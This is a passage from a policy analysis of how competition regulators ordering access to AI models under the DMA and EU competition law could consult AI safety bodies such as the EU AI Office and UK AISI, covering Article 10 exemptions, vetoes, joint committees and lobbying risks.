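| EU AI Office | Inside the European Commission | Can demand information, test the most capable models and have them restricted or withdrawn | Colleagues can consult it, with no specific duty to do so |
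| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Inside the UK's technology ministry | Tests models by agreement | No formal role, though the CMA could ask for advice |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Inside the Commerce Department | Tests models mainly by agreement | No formal role, though the Justice Department could ask for advice |

The AI Office is the best placed of the three because it is part of the Commission, which enforces the DMA, EU competition law and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Commission officials can therefore discuss a conflict before they order a remedy. One of the two departments that received the Board's letter also houses the AI Office. But if the Commission ordered a remedy despite the AI Office's objection, the public might never learn of the objection.

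The AI Act requires national bodies that supervise AI products to report to competition authorities each year on anything they find that may matter for competition law. It does not require competition authorities to warn those bodies before ordering access to a model.

The current work on guidelines has the same gap, since nobody seems to be writing any on competition remedies and AI safety. The EDPB has a draft on the DMA and privacy and, according to its *109th Plenary meeting*, is preparing guidelines with the AI Office on the AI Act and privacy.

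A safety body that knows about a danger may be unable to tell a competition regulator. Suppose AISI has tested the hacking model of Alder, the imaginary lab from the section on legal tests, and found that its filters fail. If Alder allowed the tests on condition that the results stayed confidential, AISI might need Alder's permission to tell the CMA. Alder would probably agree if the results supported its refusal to serve a rival and object if they undermined it. Privacy regulators also have difficulty sharing information. AZOP's *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's privacy regulator, links to a call by the Board for a legal basis for regulators to share information.

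Without a formal channel, safety and security arguments reach competition authorities mainly through the companies and public consultations. In the Google case, for example, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warned that a wide range of recipients would create more points of vulnerability (*Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law to the European Commission*). The warning is sensible, but a private organisation can't inspect Google's systems or the recipients' security before giving it.

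### Could Article 10 of the DMA cover dangerous AI?

Under Article 10, the Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a particular DMA duty on grounds of public security or public health, on request or on its own initiative. The Commission has three months to decide on a complete request and must review an exemption at least once a year. In urgent cases it can suspend the duty while it decides.

These grounds could cover some of the worst AI hazards. An AI system that helped people attack hospitals or power stations would threaten public security, and one that helped them engineer an epidemic would also threaten public health. As with search data, the Commission could exclude one dangerous company and keep the remedy for everyone else. PPC Land reports that Google would need "credible indications" of a threat to public security.

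If a certified assistant on Android turned out to be helping criminals take over people's phones, Google could suspend the assistant under the interoperability decision and, if the threat was likely to last, ask for an exemption under Article 10. That would be much better than closing Android to every rival.

Article 10 would be less useful for frontier models. It covers only the DMA duties that apply to a gatekeeper's designated services. Those services can include search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such. If the Commission ordered access to a model under Article 102, the general ban on abuse of dominance, Article 10 would not apply. The developer would have to rely on an objective justification or persuade the Commission to write safeguards into the order.

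Article 10 would also be hard to use against a gradual danger. A slightly faster race between developers is not a clear threat in the way a stolen hacking tool is, even if the race eventually does more harm. A safety body also can't make a formal request, so if neither the gatekeeper nor the Commission acts, the AI Office has no separate way to get a decision on its concerns.

The July decision leaves Google, not a public body, to judge whether a hostile state controls an applicant. Wolters Kluwer objects that governments normally make such judgements when they screen foreign investment, using intelligence and diplomatic sources that Google lacks. Stalla-Bourdillon and da Rosa Lazarotto (2024), in *Search queries and anonymisation*, had already asked whether letting gatekeepers set conditions for access would strengthen their position. A safety agency would be a better judge of hostile control,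 with Google only supplying evidence.

### Consultation, vetoes and joint committees

The simplest way to involve AI safety bodies in these decisions would be to copy the duty to consult from *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*. A competition authority that planned to open access to a frontier model would have to consult the relevant safety body, which would have a fixed time to reply. If the body did not reply in time, the authority could go ahead.

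This need not take long. The Commission completed the search-data proceedings in 170 days, including the Board's 19. A 30-day deadline would use about a sixth of the six months the DMA allows, while Google's proposal for 90 more days of development and testing would have used half. However, Talus complained of too little time, and a safety body would need longer if it had to run new tests.

AISI would also need a right to the evidence. In March 2025 the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data. It gained access in July, found inconsistencies in the data and received a new dataset in September, according to PPC Land. The Commission can fine companies that withhold information, whereas AISI could only ask for it.

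A veto would offer more protection than a warning, which the competition authority could ignore. Governments that screen foreign investment already have a similar power over mergers, and can block a deal that a competition authority has approved. But each additional body with a veto makes it more likely that a good remedy will be wrongly blocked. If each of three bodies would wrongly block one good remedy in five, and their mistakes were independent, about 49% of good remedies would fail. If each body noticed 60% of dangerous remedies, the three together would catch 94%, compared with 60% for one alone. Giving many bodies a veto therefore makes sense only if a dangerous remedy would do far more harm than a good one would do good.

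A joint technical committee could keep checking the remedy after it begins. The US search judgment has such a committee, and a future one could include a specialist from a safety institute. This would suit a remedy that lasts for years, such as supervised access to a model, because the committee could tighten the conditions when a new attack appeared. It would help little with published weights, since nobody could change the conditions afterwards. Experts also need time to agree, and companies may use their disagreements to delay.

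Each of these arrangements would create another body for lobbyists to try to influence. During the consultation on search data, Google contacted more than 60 outside organisations and individuals, and at least 30 of them made submissions or contacted the Commission. At least 18 of the respondents had a recent link with Google, such as funding, membership or employment. One leaflet warned that the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited companies could receive them. PPC Land reports that the Commission still assessed every submission on its merits.

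A safety institute might find such pressure harder to resist. If it depends on developers for early access to their models, it has a reason to avoid offending them. A developer facing a competition order would want the institute to call the order dangerous, and rivals would lobby the institute too. This pressure would be easier to see if the institute published its advice before the final decision, along with a list of the companies it had met. It would have to keep some details of a hazardous capability secret, but it could still publish its conclusion and the conditions it recommended.

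A safety body's veto is easiest to justify when an order would make a developer publish its model's weights or hand them to a rival, because a mistake would be permanent. The safety body should have to give its reasons by a deadline, and a court should be able to review them. When an order requires access through the developer's own servers, consulting the safety body is usually enough, provided someone can suspend access as soon as a serious danger appears.
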